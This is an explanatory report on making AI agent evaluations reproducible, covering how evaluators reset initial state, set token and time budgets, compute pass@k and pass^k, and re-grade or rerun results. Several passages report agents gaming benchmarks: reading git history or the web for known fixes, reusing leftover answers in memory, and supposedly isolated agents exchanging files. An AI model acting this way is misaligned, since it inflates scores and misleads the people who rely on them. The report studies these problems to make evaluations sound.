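# Reproducibility of agent evaluation runs: starting state, fixed limits and selection among attempts

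## What an agent evaluation run is, and what it means to repeat one

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system works on a problem over many steps, acting on an environment, and a program then scores the result. The system is usually a language model that can run commands, edit files, browse the web or operate a database. Companies use the scores to choose between models and to decide whether a change to a product helped, and public leaderboards use them to track progress. The score is usually the percentage of problems solved, like an exam mark, but it depends on much more than an exam mark does, and checking it takes more than grading the same work again.

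### One task from start to score

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems drawn from issue reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of them concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class divides a long list into pages, and the issue is a request to let programmers loop over a Paginator directly and get its pages one by one.

The *evaluation harness* is the software that prepares the environment, starts the agent, enforces limits, and grades and records the run. For this task, before the model reads anything, the harness opens a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) that holds Django's code as it stood before the fix. The *initial state* is everything that the agent can read, or that can affect it, at that point.

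A language model only produces text, so a program called the *scaffold* gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The model writes a command, such as a search for "class Paginator". The scaffold runs the command in the container and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes the next command. This continues until the agent ends the run or reaches a limit. The *budget* is the full set of limits on model or tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money, time and computing resources. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, allowed one of its agents 200 turns.

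The *grader* is the logic that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In *SWE-bench* (2023), it takes the agent's edit as a patch (a file listing the changed lines), applies the patch to the codebase and runs the task's tests. The attempt succeeds only if the tests that failed before the fix now pass and those that passed before still pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all count as failures.

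Other benchmarks follow much the same order but grade different things. In Harbor, the harness that runs the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, a task consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script that writes a number into a reward file. *DocOps* also used Harbor and ran its checks only after the agent had exited.

An agent evaluation run produces a score, a final state of the files, and a *transcript*, which is the full record of model outputs, tool calls and results. The transcript and the final state can disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end that it has booked the flight, when the outcome that matters is whether the database contains a reservation.

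A *task* is one problem with a defined starting state and a defined test of success. An *attempt* is one try by the agent at one task, from starting state to graded result. Harbor's *Core Concepts* and Anthropic call this a trial, and other authors call it a rollout or a run. In this report, a *run* is one pass of a fixed agent over the whole task set with one attempt at each task, so a run on SWE-bench Verified contains 500 attempts. An *agent* is a language model together with its scaffold, and a score measures the two together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists results on its terminal benchmark page by combination of model and tool because the same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold.

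### How this differs from marking a list of answers

An agent changes its surroundings as it works. If it deletes a file at step 5, every later step happens on a computer without that file. On a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, a wrong answer to question 7 doesn't affect question 8.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the course of an attempt as one long sequence:

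$$\tau = C_1 \oplus G_1 \oplus R_1 \oplus G_2 \oplus R_2 \oplus \dots \oplus G_K \oplus R_K$$

Here $C_1$ is the opening instructions, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ is what the environment returns, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces end to end. The model generates each $G_k$ from everything before it, so a difference anywhere in the sequence becomes part of the input to every later step.

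The Django task shows how a small difference between attempts can lead to different outcomes. Bjarnason and colleagues gave it twice to the same agent, the model Qwen3-32B in a minimal scaffold, at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. In theory the two attempts should have been identical, but they matched only for the first 93 tokens. At token 94 one attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then guessed the path of the file and searched inside it, while the second searched a whole directory. The first attempt failed because it put the new method in a place that broke Python's syntax, and the second succeeded.

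This pair of attempts was chosen as an illustration, but attempts routinely diverge. The software that serves a model splits its arithmetic across processors and groups requests in changing batches, and the rounding errors change with the batches. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, two attempts first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 only delays the divergence, which moves the scores of whole runs by a few percentage points.

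An agent's score also depends on the grader, tasks and scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with a random element that nobody could reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% after repairs and with a less restrictive scaffold. Because both changes were made together, the two scores don't show how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

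Graders also sometimes accept incorrect solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated further tests for patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. On average, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the reference solution. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so 29.6% is not an error rate, but a success on SWE-bench means only that the patch passed a particular set of tests.

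### Re-grading, rerunning and rebuilding

People tend to use "reproducing the result" to describe three quite different ways of checking a reported score.

In *re-grading*, the checker grades the stored patches, answers or transcripts again without rerunning the agent. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a command for this, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to score the log of a finished evaluation with a different scorer. If the same grader gives the same score, the checker knows that the reported number follows from the stored outputs. If the score differs, either the tests are unstable or the grader is itself a language model, whose verdicts can vary. Re-grading can still involve model calls, and UK AISI's *inspect score* documentation warns that the command uses the model endpoint and other settings recorded in the log.

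Re-grading with a *different* grader shows how much a score depends on the grading rule. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) did this with published outputs from several benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, independent grading code moved the score by only 0.6 percentage points. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, the paper compared a grader that inspects the final database with graders that inspect the agent's tool calls. The choice of grader moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. The MLE-Bench gap is the largest but the least worrying, because the two pass rates plainly measure different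 things. The τ-bench gap is more worrying because a reader would take either number as the success rate on the same tasks.

A re-grade doesn't show whether the agent would solve the tasks again. To test that, the checker has to *rerun* the evaluation, which means making fresh attempts with the same frozen setup (model, scaffold, harness, tasks, initial states and budget). The transcripts will almost never match word for word, but the distribution of results should be the same. Suppose the agent has a fixed probability of solving each task. A run is then one draw per task, and two runs of the same setup have the same expected score even though the agent solves somewhat different tasks in each. If the scores vary no more than chance would produce, the reported score was typical rather than lucky. Agreement between reruns doesn't rule out faults in the setup, however. A broken grader, or a leftover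 file that gives away the answer, will be present every time, so the scores will agree even though they are wrong.

*Rebuilding* means that an outside group reassembles the setup from its published description, on its own machines. Agreement here is the most convincing, because the result has held with different people, different hardware and some different code, and the description was complete enough to work from. Rebuilding is also the hardest check to carry out. Masters and colleagues point out that a scaffold ties together the model, the prompt wording, the tools, the retry logic and the environment, and that a changed model endpoint or library version can alter an agent's behaviour before a later group can rerun it. The group must also pay for all the attempts again.

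Two implementations of the same evaluation can give very different scores even when no agent is involved. The same copy of the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, under evaluation code from Berkeley, and 48.8 under a popular open-source harness. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt templates and how each program extracts the answer. An agent evaluation has these parts plus tools, containers and limits, so its scores can probably differ even more between implementations.

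When an outside group rebuilds an evaluation and gets a different result, it is hard to tell why from that result alone. The group may have built something different, the original run may have been lucky, or the graders may not match. The easiest way to find out is to score both groups' stored outputs with one grader, which removes any difference in grading, and then rerun the original setup to check whether the first result was luck. Any remaining gap comes from differences between the setups. This requires the original group to have kept its outputs.

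Terminal-Bench numbers its versions according to whether old attempts must be rerun, re-graded or neither. The first number goes up when the tasks or the agent's environment change, and agents then need fresh attempts. The second goes up when only the grading changes, so re-grading the stored attempts is enough. The third goes up when old results remain valid. The move from 3.0 to 4.0 raised the first number because it changed the time, processors and memory available to agents and removed eight tasks.

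### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

If a rerun should reproduce a distribution, a score has to say which feature of the distribution it estimates. Three measures are in common use:

- pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

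The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that this estimate can have high variance. They made a larger number n of attempts per task (200 in their case) and averaged over every possible group of k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and gave it an estimator of the same form. With N tasks and $c_i$ successes in n attempts at task i:

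$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes. For k = 1, both formulas reduce to the average of $c_i/n$, which is pass@1.

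Take a single task with 3 successes in 10 attempts. Ten attempts form 45 pairs. In 3 of these pairs both attempts succeeded, in 21 exactly one did, and in 21 neither did. So:

- pass@1 = 3/10 = 0.30
- pass@2 = (3 + 21)/45 = 0.53
- pass^2 = 3/45 = 0.07

Putting the observed rate of 0.30 straight into the probability formulas, instead of counting pairs of attempts, gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for pass@2, which is too low, and 0.3² = 0.09 for pass^2, which is too high. This shortcut in effect draws two attempts *with replacement*, so one time in ten it pairs an attempt with itself, and such a pair cannot be one success and one failure. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortcut for pass@k is biased.

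Averaging over tasks has to come last. If an agent always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other, its pass@1, pass@2 and pass^2 are all 0.5. Another agent that solves each task half the time also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@2 is 0.75 and its pass^2 is 0.25. So calculating one measure from another requires the counts for each task. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The agent's chance of success must therefore have been close to 1 on some tasks and close to 0 on others.

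The appropriate measure depends on how the agent will be used. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts, so it suits cases where somebody can check each attempt and discard the bad ones. A customer who asks an airline's agent to change a flight gets one attempt, and Yao and colleagues devised pass^k for tasks like this. The measures can differ widely. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

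### Development runs and evaluation runs

A *development run* is one whose result may lead to a change in the agent, the harness or the settings. An *evaluation run* is one that the evaluators make after freezing everything, and they report its result whatever it is.

Development runs and evaluation runs can look identical in a log file, so some groups use different tasks for each. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), in which AI agents work on research problems such as improving another agent, divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 *held-out tasks*, which are not used while the agent is being developed. The unmodified agent solved 21 of the 36 development tasks (58.33%), which served as the baseline for later changes. Only runs on the held-out tasks could count as evaluation runs.

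## Restoring the initial state before every attempt

Agents change the computers they work on, so two attempts with the same model, scaffold and settings may not be comparable. Suppose a task asks an agent to set up a web server. If the first attempt succeeds and nobody cleans up, the second starts with a working server and could pass without doing anything. If the first attempt leaves a broken server running, the second may fail because that server still occupies the network port. The harness has to restore the computer's entire initial state before each attempt, which includes much more than its files.

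### What the harness has to restore

*Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering agents' training runs after crashes, divides an environment's state into the file system, the runtime (running programs and their memory) and external systems. The table below breaks these down further and adds the agent's own notes, which the scaffold usually keeps.

| Part of the initial state | How a leftover could change the next attempt |
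|---|---|
| Files and installed software | The agent finds a half-finished solution |
| Version history | Old entries contain an earlier attempt's solution |
| Databases | An old order makes the final records wrong |
| Caches | A page still shows the prices from the last attempt |
| Running processes | An old server occupies a port |
| Accounts | The shopping basket is full, or the site has locked the account |
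| Clock | "Next weekend" has moved to different dates |
| Device memory, such as a graphics card's | A new program reads results that an earlier one computed |
| The agent's saved notes | The agent reads how it solved the task last time |

Evaluators sometimes keep the agent's notes on purpose. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of research tasks under two settings. In the stateful setting, the agent keeps one session and one workspace throughout, so it can see its earlier files, results and feedback. In the stateless setting, every task gets a new session and a clean workspace. The stateful setting is suited to testing whether an agent learns from experience, but its attempts depend on one another, so a rerun has to repeat the whole series. To measure ordinary pass@1 for an agent with a memory feature, the evaluator can empty the memory or load the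 same saved notes before every attempt.

### Resetting with containers, virtual machines and databases

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a forum. Each website comes as a Docker image with scripts for resetting it, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*. Docker is a widely used program for running containers, and an *image* is a read-only copy of a file system, which here includes the website's code and its database. When the harness starts a container, Docker adds an empty writable layer on top of the image, and the agent's changes go into that layer. A reset then has four steps:

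1. Stop the container, which ends its processes.
2. Delete the container together with its writable layer.
3. Start a new container from the same image.
4. Wait until the website and its database respond, then log the agent in again.

If the agent placed an order in the shop, the order disappears at step 2. The reset doesn't change anything outside the container. Docker lets operators attach storage from the host computer, and that storage remains after the harness deletes the container. The agent's browser normally runs outside the website's container, so its cookies and cached pages need their own reset. Containers use the host's clock, so the restored shop opens on a later date than before. An image contains files but not the memory of running programs, so if a task should begin with a program already running, the harness has to start it and bring it to the right point.

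OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer-use tasks, resets a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The harness restores the machine from a saved image and boots it. It then downloads the task's files, opens them in the right application and sometimes presses keys to put the cursor in place. One task, for example, shows the agent an open presentation and asks it to duplicate the last two slides. Some virtual-machine snapshots save memory as well as the disk, so restoring them brings back open windows and running programs, but a snapshot of the disk alone requires a fresh boot.

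The setup steps after booting can go wrong even when the image is correct. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes a task that asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor. The setup presses the down-arrow key eight times to reach the ninth line, which works only if the word processor, LibreOffice Writer, has finished loading. On Amazon's cloud, LibreOffice could take a minute to open on first launch because the machine fetched parts of its disk only when it needed them. Two attempts from the same image could therefore start with the cursor in different places. XLANG Lab, which developed the benchmark, made the harness wait for files to open, adjusted the delays for different machine types and cut the image from 50 GB to 25 GB. It also moved the starting files off Google Drive, which sometimes blocked everyone's downloads when too many people used the files.

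A database restore resets only the database. The harness saves a copy of it once, then replaces the current tables with that copy before each attempt. In an online shop, this removes new orders and resets stock levels, but it doesn't affect uploaded pictures, cached pages, a separate search index or a confirmation email already sent. Reloading the copy is safer than deleting only the new rows, because many databases continue their numbering after a deletion and would give the next attempt's first order a different number.

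Small differences like these matter when the grader inspects the database. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running several agent benchmarks under one harness, calculates the correct final state by replaying a reference solution from the same initial state, then compares it with the state the agent left. If an old order remains after the reset, an agent that does everything right could still fail. *WebArena Verified*, a repaired edition of WebArena, also inspects the website's stored data for tasks that change it.

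Xu and colleagues timed six ways of saving and restoring state. CRIU is a Linux tool that saves the memory of running programs, Podman is an alternative to Docker, and checkpoint-lite is the team's own prototype. Each time is in seconds and covers one save plus one restore.

| Method | What it restores | Nothing changed | 2 GB of memory changed | 2 GB of files changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Memory | 0.06 | 1.4 | – |
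| Docker | Files | 0.4 | – | 6.9 |
| Podman | Files | 0.8 | – | 12.9 |
| Podman with CRIU | Memory and files | 1.7 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| checkpoint-lite | Memory and files | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Amazon virtual machine | A virtual machine | 353 | – | – |

Xu and colleagues want agents to jump back and forth between states in the middle of a task, so even a few seconds is too slow. An evaluation needs only one reset per attempt, so a slower reset is acceptable. At 353 seconds each, resets for all 361 OSWorld tasks would take about 35 hours on one machine, or about 43 minutes if spread over the 50 machines that XLANG Lab can run at once.

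People are tempted to take shortcuts when resets are slow. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents on phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. Its environment therefore returns only to the home screen after most attempts and does a full reset occasionally, so changes to the files and the clipboard can carry over. The paper treats this carryover as useful practice for a messy world. That is defensible in training, but in an evaluation it would make an attempt's result depend on earlier attempts.

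### How leftovers raise and lower scores

In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier attempts. Git is the program most software projects use to record versions of their code. Deleting an earlier attempt's files doesn't restore the initial state if the agent saved its work in git, because the history still contains that work.

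KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics cards. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that it failed to clear the correct answers from the card's memory, so a program could obtain them by reading outside its own area. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write such programs, describes a related bug that exposed the answer even to programs that stayed within their own area. The harness ran the reference program just before the program under test, which then reused the same block of memory for its output. A program that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. The fix was to run the tested program first. A reset between attempts wouldn't have solved this, because the harness left the answer in memory during a single attempt.

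Leftovers from an earlier attempt can also do a lot of harm. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately started agents from states that other agents had left behind. They had three agents attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and kept 198 final states in which the agent had declared the work complete but the hidden tests still failed. To restore these states on Terminal-Bench, they replayed the recorded commands in a fresh environment and saved the whole machine, including live processes. Five other agents then received the original request and one of these states, with no mention of an earlier attempt.

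When agents started from the leftovers of failed attempts, success was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on Terminal-Bench than from clean starts on the same tasks. Gemini-3.8-Flash dropped from 72.2% to 20.0% on DeepSWE, although the median leftover state there already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The agents mostly accepted the earlier work. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE attempts, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The ranking of the agents also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but lost to it by 15.2 points from the leftovers. Because Li and colleagues selected only failed attempts, these drops don't estimate the effect of a careless reset, which would also leave some correct solutions in place. They do show that the starting state alone can change a score by more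 than the gap between competing models.

Attempts that run at the same time can also share state. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages and files.

Shared state has another, purely statistical cost, which is that failures come in groups. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can cause correlated failures, so that several attempts fail for one reason that has nothing to do with the agent. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at a task on one machine. There is a 20% chance that an old job has filled the disk, in which case all ten fail. Otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. The expected success rate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the disk problem lowers the expected score by 12 points. It also makes the ten results less informative. If p is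 the success probability and every pair among n attempts has correlation ρ, the variance of the observed success rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr] \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent attempts that would give the same variance. In the example, the covariance between two attempts is the variance of the machine's success rate, 0.6² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0576. The variance of a single result is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496, so ρ is about 0.23 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.25. Ten attempts tell the evaluator about as much as three independent ones. Making more attempts on the same machine hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.3. Spreading the ten attempts over ten separately prepared machines would make them independent again, though the expected score would stay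 at 0.48 until somebody fixed the disks.

### When the starting state already contains the answer

A harness can reliably restore the same starting state even when that state is flawed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks therefore covers resetting the state and the flaws it may contain in separate items. Item T.4 requires the harness to clear old data and state before a new task starts. Item T.5 requires benchmark developers to isolate agents from the correct answers, and item T.6 requires a reproducible setup that is frozen when the benchmark is released. A benchmark whose repository history includes the fix can satisfy T.4 and T.6 but fail T.5.

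An agent can easily find the answer in a project's history when the task comes from a real bug that somebody has since fixed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. In a variant of the harness that kept the project's full history, the agent searched it for the issue number, found a commit (a saved version) with the fix, and copied the fix almost line for line. The paper's default harness prevents this by deleting the history and creating a new repository with a single commit.

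In 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, audited how often agents retrieve known fixes on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all the tasks without seeing which had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the repository's history in 9%.

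Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked internet access except to an approved list of sites for downloading packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

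The undeserved share of the score was apparently smaller than 63%. If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, those successes covered about 55% of all tasks, yet the score fell by only 14.1 points under the stricter harness. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself when it had to. The 14.1 points might also overstate the advantage from retrieved answers, since the stricter harness blocked documentation that a programmer could legitimately look up. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that Cursor's images were made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed future history.

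Cursor's commercial position deserves some weight. It competes with other companies' coding agents and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. On the other hand, the audit embarrassed its own model more than any other, and other groups have found smaller effects in the same direction:

- Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, who work at Amazon, found that leaked history in SWE-bench Pro's public containers inflated pass@1 by up to 6.9% for the affected models.
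- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed future commits from the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, where an earlier clean-up had covered only the Python projects. None of eight models scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0.

Both studies isolate the effect of history, whereas Cursor blocked access to both the history and the internet. Its auditor found web lookups far more often than history searches, so the larger drop isn't surprising.

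A task's image can still contain clues after the history is removed. One SWE-bench Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the task's image contained a later version of jq without the bug. According to Jain, the agent tried and failed to reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

### What nobody can restore

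An evaluator can't restore the public web to an earlier state. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live internet data. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, and the grader looks for elements at exact positions on a TripAdvisor page. If TripAdvisor reorganises the page, no agent can pass. XLANG Lab lists other problems its developers ran into: a car-rental site began requiring visitors to prove they were human, other sites blocked the machines' addresses, and an internet speed-test site removed the export button that one task needed. The developers replaced some sites and extended booking periods from four months to more than eight so that dates would stay available longer.

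These repairs keep the tasks solvable, but they also change the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 update altered most of OSWorld's instructions and grading functions, and the developers have changed about another 10% of the instructions since. Part of an apparent improvement between two dates may therefore come from easier or clearer tasks. Most evaluators also leave out eight OSWorld tasks that need Google Drive, because Google accounts are awkward to automate. Evaluators can't fully reset an account because the provider controls part of its state. They can delete files from it but can't erase the provider's record of suspicious logins. They also can't fully undo an agent's social media post, because other people may already have read it.

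Changes in software packages are harder to notice. A setup script that doesn't specify a package's version installs whatever is newest that day. Storing exact versions in the image keeps the initial packages the same, but an agent may install more while it works. For those, the evaluator can provide a local copy of the package registry from a fixed date.

An evaluator can't freeze a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider may change the model while keeping the same name. The testing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name that the researcher requested and the name that the provider reports back. This catches a change only if the provider reports a different name. If the model's weights are public, evaluators can keep their own copy.

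### Frozen copies and recordings

Live websites change over time, so WebArena uses copies that change only when the agent changes them. For open-web research tasks, evaluators can instead save a fixed collection of pages. Zhu, Li and colleagues compared live web access with such a collection for two models on each of two benchmarks. Scores were higher with the saved pages in all four comparisons, by 7.0, 7.5, 34.5 and 37.7 points. The largest gain was for GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 30.6% to 68.3%.

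Some of that gap came from failures of the live web, such as vanished pages, sites that returned garbage to automated visitors, and text so full of advertising that it used up the agent's token allowance. But the collection was built from the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked by hand, and searching a small set of relevant, clean pages is easier than searching the whole web. The paper therefore warns against reading the gap as a measurement of how much the web's instability lowers scores. Results from a frozen collection can be compared with each other, but they won't predict how well the agent does on the live web.

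*Record-and-replay* goes further and stores every exchange between an agent and the outside world. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents a tool that sits between the agent and the network, saves each request with its response, and later plays the responses back without network access. The tool reproduced the original run in all 250 replays across five workloads. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because the tool also records calls to a hosted model, so the replayed model can't make a different choice. Such a replay is very useful for finding a bug in the scaffold, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again.

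To test a new attempt against a recording, the evaluator has to let the model generate fresh text and use the recording only for the tools' responses. This fails when the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. If the original attempt searched for "cheap hotels New York" and the new one searches for "budget hotels Manhattan", the recording has no matching response. Attempts at the same task routinely diverge within the first hundred tokens, so unmatched calls are common and start early. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with fixed lists of responses and says that the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls.

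None of the available rules for handling an unrecorded request is very good. Returning an error penalises an agent for leaving the recorded path, even if its new idea was better. Passing the request to the live service brings back the drift that the recording was supposed to remove, and returning the closest recorded response may give the agent false information. A working simulation, like WebArena's shop, can respond to unrecorded requests, so it suits fresh attempts better than a recording does. However, it takes far more work to build, and the harness has to reset it between attempts.

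### Checking that the reset worked

The most direct check is to compare *fingerprints* of the initial state. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the string. Just before the agent starts, the harness can hash every file and the contents of the database, and list the installed packages, running processes, open ports and git commits. It then compares the result with a reference from a known clean start. Some items always differ, such as process numbers and the times in log files, so the evaluator has to exclude them by name. A fingerprint covers only what the evaluator included, which usually leaves out graphics-card memory and external accounts. It also can't show that the starting state is sound, because a repository that already contains the fix the agent is asked to write has the same fingerprint every time.

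Shuffling the order of the tasks can reveal leftovers that the fingerprint missed. If task 12 always follows task 11, whatever task 11 leaves behind affects task 12 in every run, so the results look consistent across runs. With a new random order in each run, the evaluator can compare how often agents solve task 12 directly after task 11 with how often they solve it at other times. This takes many runs because ordinary variation between attempts is large. To test a suspected leak with fewer attempts, the evaluator can prepare several machines, make two consecutive attempts at the same task on each, and check whether the second attempts do better or worse than the first.

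Evaluators should also run an agent that does nothing, because a benchmark that gives it credit can make other agents' scores look much better than they are. On SWE-bench it should score zero, since every task includes tests that fail at the start. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of these tasks involve an impossible request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a success.

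The evaluator can also test the reset by running the do-nothing agent twice, once on a fresh machine and once after a real agent has solved the task and the harness has reset the machine. If the do-nothing agent fails the first time and passes the second, the reset has left the earlier solution in place.

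## Setting limits on calls, tokens, time and computing resources

An agent that starts from a perfectly restored environment can still pass or fail depending on when the harness stops it. If an agent needs 25 minutes to repair a database and the limit is 20, it gets the same score as an agent that can't repair databases at all. The score therefore reflects the limits as well as the agent's ability. Evaluators still need limits, because a stuck agent would keep spending money until somebody noticed.

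### A score is one point on a curve

Take any resource, such as tokens, and let $C_i$ be the amount that an attempt at task i needs in order to succeed. $C_i$ varies from attempt to attempt, and it is infinite for an attempt that would never succeed. With N tasks, the expected score at budget B is

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i \le B)$$

This is pass@1 as a function of the budget B. Suppose that out of ten attempts at a task, an agent succeeds within 100,000 tokens on six, needs 400,000 tokens on two, and would never succeed on the other two. The task then contributes 0.6 to the average at a budget of 100,000 tokens and 0.8 at 400,000. A published score is the value of this function at one B. In practice, several limits apply to an attempt at once, so raising one has no effect if the agent keeps reaching another.

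The curves of two agents can cross. For example, an agent called Quick might start editing code straight away, while one called Thorough first reads the project and runs its tests. Both attempt the same 100 tasks, and the table gives the number each solved.

| Token limit per attempt | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 46 | 38 |
| 1 million | 49 | 54 |
| 3 million | 50 | 63 |

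Quick wins by 8 points at 300,000 tokens and loses by 5 at 1 million. Anyone who has the whole table but publishes only one row can therefore choose the winner. Even without bad intentions, Thorough's developers would be choosing the limit after seeing the results if they got a poor result at 300,000 tokens, decided that the limit was "too tight" and reran at 1 million.

Curves from real evaluations also cross. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with unusually large token limits. It compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them among ten short attempts, which counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short attempts overtook the long one at about 219,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench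 2.0, they did not overtake it until somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens.

An evaluator can use the same attempts for every point on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best result, then calculated the average score at every lower token limit from those records. This works only if the limit doesn't affect how the agent behaves. An agent that knows it has 100,000 tokens may skip tests it would run with 10 million.

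The method also can't go beyond the limit that the evaluators used. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates security agents, found almost no benefit from larger budgets for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Because the original attempts had a low limit, the paper warns against concluding that the model can't use a larger budget.

The scoring rule also affects measured success rates. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and credited the best submission, even if the agent later replaced it with a worse one, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. An agent with more time can also ruin a working solution.

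### Counting calls

A limit on model calls is the easiest to enforce. The harness counts each time the scaffold sends the conversation to the model (many authors call this a turn or a step). The limit favours agents that do a lot in each call. An agent that thinks at length and then writes a script with ten commands uses one call, while a more cautious agent might use ten.

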